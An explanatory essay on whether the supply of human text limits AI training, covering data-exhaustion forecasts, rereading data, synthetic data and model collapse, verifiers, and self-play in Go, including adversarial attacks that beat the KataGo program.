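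In the past, the largest training datasets grew about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens would reach 300 trillion in about three and a half years. Villalobos and colleagues gave 2028 as the median date for using up the supply, with an 80 percent chance that it would happen between 2026 and 2032. The supply would run out sooner if developers trained smaller models on more text than the scaling law recommends, as many do because small models are cheaper to run. At five times the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters, the supply would last until 2027, and at 100 times, only until 2025.

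This forecast, from June 2024, is Epoch AI's latest revision. An earlier version, from 2022, predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The forecast changed mainly because of two research findings, not because people had written more. Researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can train a model better than hand-picked collections of books and papers, which made the estimated supply five times larger. They also found that models can be trained effectively on the same text more than once, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five. So the size of the supply depends partly on what the learner can use.

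Other sources of human data would help less than one might expect. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that all the images on the web are equivalent to 300 trillion tokens and all the video to 1,350 trillion. Private messages and closed social networks could raise the supply of text to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but at the current rate of growth this would delay running out by only a year and a half, and using them would seriously violate people's privacy. Paying people to write is possible in principle, but ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

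In December 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, told a machine learning conference that pretraining "as we know it will unquestionably end" because there is only one internet (Computing, *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*). He called data "the fossil fuel of AI" and said that we have reached "peak data" (CEOInterviews, *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*). He expected AI agents and synthetic data, meaning data generated by models or programs, to come next.

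### Getting more out of the same text

Fuel is gone once someone burns it, but a model can read a text again. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how much rereading is worth. If a model reads *U* different tokens once and then rereads them *R* times, their formula gives the amount of fresh text that would have had the same effect:

$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right), \qquad R^{*} \approx 15.4$$

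Training on 100 billion unique tokens four times is equivalent to training once on about 370 billion, close to the full 400 billion. Training on them forty times is equivalent to only about 1.5 trillion instead of 4 trillion, and more repetition can't raise this above about 1.6 trillion. Muennighoff and colleagues also found that adding computer code to the training data could stretch a supply of text by a further factor of two.

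In this formula, additional readings eventually have no effect, but Kim and colleagues found that they can do harm. They trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, with as much computation as the models could use. With the usual methods, too many readings made predictions of new text worse, because the models had begun to memorize the training text. Making the models bigger also stopped helping, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen some runs like this but left most of them out when fitting their formula.

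At this point the models appeared to have learned all they could from the environment. Kim and colleagues then kept the text the same and changed the learner. They made weight decay, the penalty on large weights, up to about 30 times stronger than usual, and performance then kept improving as models got bigger. They also trained several models from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. This may work because each model picks up on different features of the text.

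| Method, with the same 200 million tokens | Lowest error |
|---|---|
| Usual training, best settings | 3.75 |
| Strong weight decay, one unlimited model | 3.43 |
| Unlimited number of models with 300 million parameters | 3.27 |
| Unlimited number of unlimited models | 3.17 |

The usual method would need 5.17 times as much text to reach an error of 3.17. The last three rows are extrapolated from smaller runs, because nobody can train an unlimited number of models of unlimited size. But a group of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each was actually trained, and it did as well as the usual method would with 3.75 times as much text.

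This test distinguishes an environment that caps capability from one where enrichment merely helps. The 200 million tokens of web text were not a binding cap, because a better learner did better with the same text. Every method in the table has its own loss floor, so the scaling law's cap is real for a given way of training. But *B*, *b* and perhaps the fitted *E* describe the learner as well as the text.

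It is uncertain how far this carries over to the largest models. Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with up to 1.6 billion tokens and predict from their curves that the advantage will persist with more data, but Llama 3's dataset was more than 9,000 times that size.

They report an even bigger gain for mathematics. They took a pretrained model and trained it further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. A group of eight such models averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, against 39.2 percent for a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. They call this a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency. Some of the improvement, though, comes from training on smaller batches of text, which raised the score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent. The model trained on 73 billion tokens didn't get the same adjustment.

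Another way to get more training from the same text is to use a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in tokens that the training program has hidden at random. An ordinary language model always predicts the next token from the ones before it, so a ten-token sentence gives it the same ten problems on every reading. There are 1,023 ways to hide at least one token in that sentence, so a diffusion model can reread it many times and still face new problems. In a 2025 comparison by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, repeated text stayed nearly as useful as fresh text for about 100 readings with diffusion models, compared with about four with ordinary models. Diffusion models need far more computation to benefit, so they do better only when text is scarce and computation is plentiful. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) argues that the field is moving toward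 those conditions, because developers can always add chips or train for longer.

### Children learn from much less

Recordings of American families suggest that children hear between about 2 and 7 million words a year. At the top of that range, a 12-year-old has heard 84 million words, or about 105 million tokens. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 140,000 times as many. Even if the fivefold gain in data efficiency held at that scale, the gap would still be a factor of about 28,000.

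The ratio exaggerates the difference in learning ability, because a language model also learns dozens of languages, several programming languages and more facts than any person knows. A fairer comparison looks at what a model can learn from the amount of text a child might hear. Kim and colleagues estimate that their best method reaches an error of 3.17 (a perplexity of about 24) with 200 million tokens, about twice the child's total, and that with unlimited text the error would level off at about 1.9 (a perplexity of about seven). So these models still have a lot to learn about ordinary text after reading twice as much as a child hears. Nobody has given children the same test, but a 12-year-old can hold a sensible conversation on an unfamiliar subject, and models trained on this little text generally can't.

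A child also gets much more than words. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued that a four-year-old has taken in more bytes through the eyes than a language model takes in from text. But bytes measure size rather than richness, and nearly all the information in the images that Finzi and colleagues tested was random. Children who are blind from birth also learn to talk, with at most a modest delay, so sight can't account for most of the gap. Conversation is a better candidate, because children can ask questions and adults respond to what they have just said. Children also start with far more built in than a language model does.

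For ordinary language, the limit is the learner rather than the amount of text. Children show that around 100 million words, together with the rest of a normal childhood, are enough for fluent speech and everyday reasoning. Developers have vastly more text than that, and a better learner would get further with it. The data is still the limit for facts the learner can't infer from what it already knows.

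### Progress since the forecasts

As of December 2026, it is too early to judge Epoch AI's forecast, because its range has only just begun and leading developers rarely say how much text they use. It is easier to check whether progress has slowed, as it should have if a shortage of text were holding models back.

The evaluator METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. They had been about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models had since reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

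The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalyzed the data to allow for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. They also don't carry over directly to everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons that others had extrapolated from METR's with OpenAI's and Google's data on their internal tasks. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's.

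Much of the progress came from reinforcement learning rather than more human text. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can reward the right ones. The models' judgment improved less. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

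The gains from reinforcement learning might soon shrink. A developer can increase the computation it uses for reinforcement learning tenfold without a much larger budget while that is a small share of its total, but not once it is half. For this reason, *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, expected progress to slow in 2026 or 2027 from about tenfold a year. A doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so progress had not slowed by November.

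In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov separated pretraining from everything else by comparing downloadable models whose base models have the same prediction error. Among models with equally good base models, scores on a broad index of ability still rose 52 percent as fast as scores at the frontier of downloadable models (range 35 to 75 percent). Roughly half of the progress therefore came from what developers do after pretraining. The split could be different for the leading companies' private models.

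Pretraining didn't stall either. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the error figures OpenAI published. The error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes these figures as evidence that pretraining still has room to improve.

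That counts against Sutskever's forecast if he meant that the gains from pretraining were nearly over. But it doesn't show that the supply of human text was growing, because bigger models, better training methods or new kinds of data could have reduced the error. The new data could include synthetic data and code similar to OpenAI's test set, which comes from the company's own codebase.

The scaling law suggests that more of the same text can't be the main reason for the fall of 0.156, which is about a sixth of GPT-4's total error. By the constants in the table, the data term for 15 trillion tokens is only about 2 to 4 percent of the total, so even unlimited text would not have lowered the error that much with the old methods. This evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive, because the constants describe general text and could be quite different for code.

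Better training methods can make up for a shortage of text. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year, partly because models use data more efficiently. If data efficiency alone improved that fast, it would offset the 2.4-fold yearly growth in datasets.

AI may also be speeding up the search for such methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR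 found most informative, so outsiders can't tell how much of the research went into better learning methods and how much into better training environments.

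## Training on text written by models

Developers who run short of human text can have a model write additional text. The process has four parts: a *source* of facts and examples, a *generator* that writes new text from them, a *filter* that selects which text to keep, and a *learner* that trains on the result. Suppose the source is a chemistry textbook and the generator is a language model that turns each chapter into questions and answers. The generator will skip some details and get others wrong, but it may also add things it learned from other books. The filter can remove wrong answers if it can detect them, though it may also discard correct answers that look unusual. The learner then retains only part of what it trains on.

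The data-processing inequality implies that rewriting the textbook adds no facts about the world unless the generator or the filter brings them in from elsewhere. Each step can also lose facts, and the losses add up if each learner becomes the next generator.

### How the losses add up

In a simple example, a learner receives 100 numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). It fits a curve by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. It then draws 100 new numbers from its curve, and the next learner receives only these.

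The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. That mean is always at least as close to them as the true one, so the estimate comes out too small, by 1 percent on average. After *t* generations, the expected variance is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_t^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{100}\right)^{t}\sigma_0^2$$

After 100 generations, the average variance across runs is about 37 percent of the original. A typical run keeps less, about 13 percent, because a few runs with much higher variance raise the average. The center of the curve also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation, so the last learner's curve is both too narrow and in the wrong place.

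Larger samples slow the loss of variance. With 10,000 numbers per generation, the expected variance falls by only 1 percent in 100 generations. Language models train on trillions of tokens, so sampling error hardly affects common words, but it can still remove rare facts. If one document in a million mentions a fact, and a model writes a million documents with every fact at its true frequency, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them mentions it, in which case a model trained only on those documents can't recover it.

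Filtering can reduce variance much more than sampling does. If a filter discards the most extreme 5 percent of the numbers in each generation, the expected variance falls by about 25 percent each time instead of 1 percent. After ten generations, about 6 percent of the original variance is left.

### The Nature experiment

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this process model collapse. In the early stage, a model loses the rare cases in the tails of the distribution. In the late stage, its output barely resembles the original data and usually varies much less. They prove a version of the bell-curve result in which the estimate of variance is correct on average. Even then, the variance eventually shrinks to zero, while the expected error in the mean grows without limit.

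They also tested OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. Training it further on Wikipedia articles lowered its perplexity on unseen articles from 115 to 34. They then split the training articles into 64-token blocks and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, to produce an artificial dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset, had it write another, and continued this way for nine generations.

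When each generation of the model trained only on text written by the previous one, perplexity got worse by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original text, perplexity got only slightly worse. The output could still become strange. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

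The models generated text using beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, and this probably made the collapse worse. Like the filter that discards extreme numbers, beam search removes rare text even if the model has learned it correctly. The more important assumption is that developers would throw away most or all of the original text.

### Keeping the original text

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of using model-written text, replacing the old training data with it or adding it to that data. The researchers trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, error on unseen stories rose. When the new stories were added to all the earlier ones, including the originals, error stayed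 the same or fell. Because adding stories made the datasets larger, the researchers also tried datasets that grew each generation but contained only the latest model's stories, and error still rose, though more slowly.

They explain the difference with linear regression, where a learner fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. Let *E*₁ be the error of the first learner, which sees only original data. After *n* generations, the expected errors are

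$$E_{\text{replace}} = E_1\,n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = E_1\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6}E_1$$

With accumulation, generation *i* supplies 1/*i* of the data, so its noise adds only *E*₁/*i*² to the squared error, where *E*₁ is the first learner's error. The total never exceeds about 1.64 *E*₁. The table gives the error as a multiple of *E*₁.

| Generations | Latest model's data only, fixed amount | Latest model's data only, growing amount | All data so far, including the original |
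|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

This result is a strong answer to the fear that models will become useless, but it doesn't show that the added data helps. The hundredth learner has 100 times as much data as the first and is still worse. If all that data were original, its error would be about 99 percent lower than the first learner's. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) similarly criticizes accumulation for leaving the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

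The language experiments were also an easy case. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the original text was already synthetic, and stories at a kindergarten reading level contain few rare facts to lose. In a test on pictures of faces, error rose slowly even with accumulation, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

### Why the dispute continued

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. It argues that making even 1 percent of the training data synthetic can cause collapse, meaning that ever larger datasets stop improving the model. In the paper's regression model, when a share *p* of the data is synthetic, the error that remains with unlimited data is roughly *p*² times the error from training on synthetic data alone. That factor is one quarter when half the data is synthetic, but one ten-thousandth at 1 percent,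 which a developer might never notice.

They also count data as synthetic if its distribution differs from that of the test data. By this definition, human text about the wrong subject could cause collapse too. Their finding that error needn't fall to zero is compatible with the accumulation result, which shows that error needn't grow forever.

Much of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because error had risen, while Gerstgrasser's group thought it showed that collapse was avoidable because error had stopped rising. Schaeffer isn't a neutral judge, having worked on both Gerstgrasser's reply and this review. But the review seems right in its main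 point, that the worst forecasts assume developers delete their old data, which they have little reason to do. Schaeffer and colleagues still regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat.

Research in 2026 turned to how much human data is needed to prevent collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small, fixed shares of human data seem not to prevent it and that enough human data can, but leaves the required amount an open question. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), collapse is inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows that this doesn't always hold when many models learn from one another. A model can train entirely on another model's output without collapsing, provided the other model learns only from sources that don't drift.

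### Rewriting web pages

Developers commonly give a model a web page and ask for a clearer version to train on, rather than having it write at random and training on everything it produces. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens to find out when model-written text helps. A generator with 7 billion parameters rewrote unfiltered web pages in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. It also wrote textbook chapters from short outlines, where it had to rely much more on what it already knew.

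Rewritten pages alone were no better than ordinary web text. But a mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text reached the same error 5 to 10 times faster in long training runs. Textbooks alone were clearly worse than web text. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds did not.

These results are evidence against the view that all synthetic data is harmful. But they cover only one generation, so they don't show what happens when the process repeats. The web pages were also unfiltered, so part of the gain may come from cleaning up bad writing. A developer with better text would need less of that. In runs with a fixed 50 billion tokens, synthetic text became less useful as the model being trained got larger.

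*BeyondWeb* (2025), a report by DatologyAI, claims larger benefits. The company sells data curation, so it has an interest in the result. It trained models on a mix of 60 percent ordinary web text and 40 percent rewritten text. The table compares their average scores on 14 tests with those of models trained only on the web text.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Web text only | With 40% rewritten text |
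|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 50.7% | 57.4% |
| 3 billion | 180 billion | 53.5% | 60.8% |
| 8 billion | 180 billion | 56.6% | 63.7% |

The web text had gone through very little selection, while the rewritten text came from a high-quality part of a different collection. Better sources therefore probably account for some of the gain of about seven points. Compared with the strongest rival synthetic dataset, the gain was 2.0 to 3.1 points.

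DatologyAI also tested whether synthetic text can make up for a shortage of natural text. A model with 1 billion parameters scored 45.5 percent when trained twice on 10 billion tokens of natural text and 46.2 percent when trained once on 20 billion. The score was still 46.2 percent when continuations written by a language model replaced half of the 20 billion tokens. Replacing the continuations with the company's own rewritten text raised it to 50.4 percent.

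The company concludes that well-designed synthetic text can overcome the data limit. But it admits that the model that wrote the continuations was trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, and the same problem applies to its own method. The learner indirectly got some of the benefit of that larger body of text. The experiment shows that a generator trained on much more text can help a small learner, but it doesn't show that the learner's own text contained enough for a score of 50.4 percent.

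Both studies found that the best generator needn't be very large. In Kang and colleagues' tests, a generator with 8 billion parameters beat one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion was no better and sometimes worse. Rewriting a page takes less knowledge than writing a textbook. Yet even the smallest generator in these tests was larger than the model trained on its text, which had only 1 billion parameters.

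### Writing out what a text implies

A rewritten page mostly repeats the original, but a generator can also connect statements that the original keeps apart. Suppose one chapter of a novel says that the captain is Mara's brother, and another says that Mara owns the stolen map. A model may learn both facts without learning that the captain's sister owns the map. A generator that has to explain how the captain and the map are related will write that fact down.

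*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 listed the people, places and ideas in each text, then explained how pairs and triplets of them were related. This produced 455 million tokens, 350 times as many as the source. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on the new text and gave it 4,609 multiple-choice questions about the originals, without access to them.

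The student model's accuracy rose from 39.5 to 56.2 percent, where guessing would give 25 percent. Training on the original texts made it slightly worse, and training on repeated paraphrases helped much less than training on the text about relations. GPT-4 scored only 51.3 percent without access to the original texts, so its prior knowledge of them can't alone explain the student's score. The facts came largely from the original texts, but GPT-4 contributed the skill of working out what they implied.

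Generating more text from the same source has a limit. The researchers model a source as a network in which each stated relation is a one-way link between two things. The generator can fill in a missing relation between two things only if a chain of links connects them. If each thing has an average of two outgoing links, placed at random in a very large network, chains connect about 63 percent of all pairs. More synthetic text brings the learner closer to knowing how those pairs are related, but learning about the other 37 percent requires a new source.

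### Improving without a stronger model

GPT-4 was much stronger than its student, so that experiment can't show whether a model could improve in the same way without a stronger model's help. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, tested this without a stronger model. They searched a body of web text for pairs of related documents, such as a scientific paper and a program based on it, and trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write the second document of a pair when given the first. They then had the model write new documents from those in the original collection, and trained a new model of the same size on the original and new documents together.

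The smaller experiment had 10 billion tokens of real text and enough computation to train on 200 billion. Repeating the real text 20 times gave an average score of 47.7 percent on six question-answering tests. Replacing some of the repeated text with 75 billion synthetic tokens added 2.3 points. A model trained on 200 billion different real tokens scored 5.5 points higher than the one trained only on repeated text, so the synthetic text provided 42 percent of the benefit of having 20 times as much real text.

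With 50 billion real tokens and a trillion tokens of training, the synthetic text added 0.8 points, just under half of the gain from using much more real text. On two tests of predicting ordinary text, however, it provided only about 15 percent of the gain from more real text, so its benefit at the larger scale is less certain than the 0.8 points suggest. Its advantage might also shrink against a better baseline, since Kim and colleagues got large gains from repeated text by changing only the training method.

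About 9 percent of the synthetic documents in the larger experiment contained a factual error that an automated check could detect, compared with 2 percent of real ones. The new model improved anyway, presumably because it learned relationships between ideas from them as well as particular facts. No outside model wrote any of the text, so this is good evidence that ordinary pretraining leaves some of the structure in a collection unlearned. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) presents the same method, but the experiment ran the loop only once, so it doesn't show that further rounds would keep helping.

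### Keeping only what passes a check

The learner can improve more reliably if the filter uses information that the generator lacks. A *verifier* is a procedure that judges an answer independently of the model that gave it, such as a proof checker or a program's tests. Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions and 100 are correct. If it trains on all of them, nine-tenths of its examples are wrong. A perfect verifier would keep only the 100 correct solutions for training.

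Imperfect verifiers can help too, but less on hard problems. If a model wrote 1,000 solutions and 100 were right, a verifier that accepts 95 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones would keep 95 right and 45 wrong solutions, so 68 percent of the training examples would be right. If only one of the 1,000 solutions were right, that share would fall to about 2 percent on average. If none were right, even a perfect verifier would keep no training examples.

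Zelikman and colleagues tried this kind of selection in 2022 with a method called STaR. A model with 6 billion parameters wrote out its reasoning on multiple-choice questions about common sense, and the researchers kept the reasoning that led to the right answer. After training on it, the model got 68.8 percent of new questions right, compared with 60.0 percent after training on the answers alone. The method used no stronger model as a teacher, but it relied on an answer key that people had written. Checking answers against the key didn't remove bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer.

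What a verifier adds depends on how it checks an answer. A proof checker only saves the model from doing the computation itself, while a laboratory test of a predicted chemical reaction supplies a new fact. Training with either kind can improve the model beyond the human examples it started with.

Verification doesn't ensure that synthetic text is varied. A model could produce thousands of correct proofs that all use the same trick, and a checker would accept every one. Training on them could make the model more accurate but less varied, as in early collapse. In 2024, Dohmatob and colleagues noted that researchers still lacked a rigorous study of how well filtering prevents collapse. Many kinds of text, such as history essays, also have no verifier as dependable as a proof checker.

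### Gains for the strongest models

A weak model can gain a lot from a stronger model's text, even if that text contains nothing new to the stronger model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues cite work in which such text was up to seven times as effective as real data, but note that the weaker model's performance soon converges to the stronger model's. Training on such text can therefore spread existing abilities efficiently, but this does not show that the strongest model could improve in the same way, since it has no stronger model to learn from.

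Even the strongest model can learn from text that has been rewritten to make the original easier to use. According to *BeyondWeb*, the developers of GPT-5, Grok and Kimi K2 all report using rewritten text or gaining from it. These reports show that rewriting is useful in practice, but they don't separate its effect from everything else that went into the models. The best controlled evidence for improvement without a teacher comes from a model with only 3 billion parameters, and rewritten text seemed to help larger models trained on it less.

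For the strongest models, verified answers are a more promising source of new ability than rewritten pages. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts can train on that solution and get better at similar problems, even if no person or other model has solved them. This works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming.

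## Self-play in games and simulated worlds

In a two-player game, the rules determine who won, so a program that plays the game has a perfectly reliable verifier built in. A program that trains by self-play, against copies or earlier versions of itself, also gets a stronger opponent every time it improves. Its training environment therefore becomes richer as it learns, without any new human data.

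### How AlphaGo Zero trained itself

The best-known example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how they started with a neural network whose settings were random. For any board position, the network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Training then repeats a loop:

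1. **Search.** Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. It favors moves that the network rates highly, that it has rarely tried, or that have led to good positions so far.
2. **Self-play.** The program chooses its moves according to how often the search tried them, and plays both sides until the game ends.
3. **Network update.** Training moves the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices, and its estimates closer to the actual results.
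4. **Stronger search.** The updated network guides the next round of searches.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60 percent and move B 10 percent. The search finds that A loses a group of stones a few moves later, so it runs 200 of its 1,600 simulations on A and 1,200 on B. Training then moves the network's probabilities toward 12.5 percent for A and 75 percent for B. When a similar position comes up again, the program tries B early and can use its simulations to look further ahead.

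Search adds a lot of strength. In the final version, the network was rated 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about 75 percent of games.

| Training time | Games of self-play | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 4.9 million | AlphaGo Lee, which had beaten the champion Lee Sedol | 100–0 |
| 40 days, with a larger network | 29 million | AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 | 89–11 |

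Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to imitate human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training. The human games were apparently a poorer training environment than AlphaGo Zero's games against itself, although the two networks also learned by different methods.

Another of their experiments kept the environment fixed and varied the learner, training four network designs on the self-play games from a finished run. A newer type of network raised the program's rating by more than 600 points, and predicting moves and winners with a single network added about 600 more. Some of the gain came from faster computation during play, but most of it probably came from better learning, which suggests that those games had not limited the older designs.

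### What people still supplied

Quanta Magazine (2017) wrote that the AlphaGo Zero breakthrough "removes a primary limit on how smart machines can become". It did remove the need for human examples, at least in Go, but people still supplied the rules, the scoring system and an input shaped like the board. They also built in the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value, and they tuned the search.

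The rules mattered most, because they gave the program a perfect simulator and a definition of winning. It could try any move and see exactly what position resulted. Assuming about 200 moves per game, the three-day run involved more than a trillion simulations. A chemist can't try a trillion reactions, and there is no agreed test of whether a country is run well.

AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess, shogi and Go with nearly the same method, so the method isn't specific to Go. All three games, however, have exact rules and a clear result.

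### Why equal opponents help, and when they don't

A beginner who plays only against a champion learns little, just as a model learns little from a problem it always fails. A learner that plays against a copy of itself wins about half the time, so better moves change the result. The copy improves along with the learner, so nobody has to adjust the difficulty.

Self-play stops improving a program once the program plays perfectly, as it can in noughts and crosses. It can also fail much earlier, because beating the latest opponent isn't always progress. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock learns to beat itself with paper, then with scissors, then with rock again, and ends up no better than when it started.

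Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that most games people enjoy contain many circles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first, but that these occur mainly among mediocre strategies. They picture a game as a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies at that level form such circles. The top is widest around the middle, where players have many styles that counter each other. It narrows toward the tip because few strategies are very strong, and toward the bottom because few lose to everything.

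"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof, each strategy has a number, which it encodes in its first moves. Both players then look up the two numbers in a table that lists who should win, and play to produce that result. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through all the strategies. Half a Go board has room for about 1,000 bits of code, enough to number about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody plays Go this way, so the proof doesn't show how often a real learner would get caught in a cycle.

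Their experiments are more informative about that. For each of several games, they collected about 1,000 players of different strengths. They then simulated learning with a small population of these players, repeatedly replacing the oldest member with the weakest player that beat the population on average. The smallest populations cycled through strategies, but those above a critical size, which depended on the game, nearly always reached the strongest strategy.

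More varied opponents make the environment richer, and here they let a stuck learner improve. DeepMind used a similar approach for the video game StarCraft II, training its program AlphaStar in a league that included "exploiters", agents trained to find the other agents' weaknesses.

AlphaGo Zero did not need a league, and Silver and colleagues saw no sign of it going in circles. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that features such as search let a program start at a higher level of skill, where there are fewer circles to get caught in. *GARIP* (2026) supports the idea that whether self-play needs a remedy for circles depends on the game. Its method stabilizes training with a running average of a program's past play, and this made programs harder to exploit in games where plain self-play goes in circles. In a game without circles, plain self-play was the hardest to exploit, and a newly trained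 opponent beat it only 25 percent of the time.

### Blind spots in superhuman Go programs

Self-play can also leave weaknesses that no copy of the program exploits. Human beginners in Go learn early about the ladder, a chain of threatened captures that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero understood ladders only late in its training. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program, often mishandled them.

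KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, had a far more serious gap. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and training it took less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. When KataGo searched ten million positions before each move, the adversary still won 72 percent.

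The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring before KataGo defends it. Human experts can learn and use this trick. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the trick also works against several other superhuman programs, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

Yet most amateurs beat the adversary, which beats KataGo, which beats even the best professionals. Wang, Gleave and colleagues treat this circle, which includes a superhuman player, as evidence against the idea that circles become less common as skill increases. The spinning top picture could still be roughly right if KataGo is far below perfect play, since a perfect player would have no such weakness. In that case, a player can be far better than people and still be exploitable.

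Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs:

- **Studying the attack.** KataGo's developer had started a small share of its self-play games from positions that contained the trick. KataGo learned to beat the original adversary, but a new one with a larger ring won 56 percent of games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary found a completely different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.
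- **An arms race.** The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final KataGo beat all the earlier attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent as much computation, beat it 81 percent of the time at a superhuman level of search.
- **A different network.** They built a Go program on a transformer instead of the usual type of image-recognition network. It also lost to ring attacks.

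Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is at fault, because a program whose only opponent matches its strength and judges positions the same way gets little incentive to explore unusual positions. If they are right, the training environment was too narrow even though it contained millions of games.

But the arms race did broaden KataGo's training environment. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against an attacker that used rings. It learned to handle the rings it had met but still lost to slightly different ones, whereas a novice can learn to defend against all of them from a short explanation. The problem was therefore at least partly KataGo's failure to generalize.

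### Hide-and-seek

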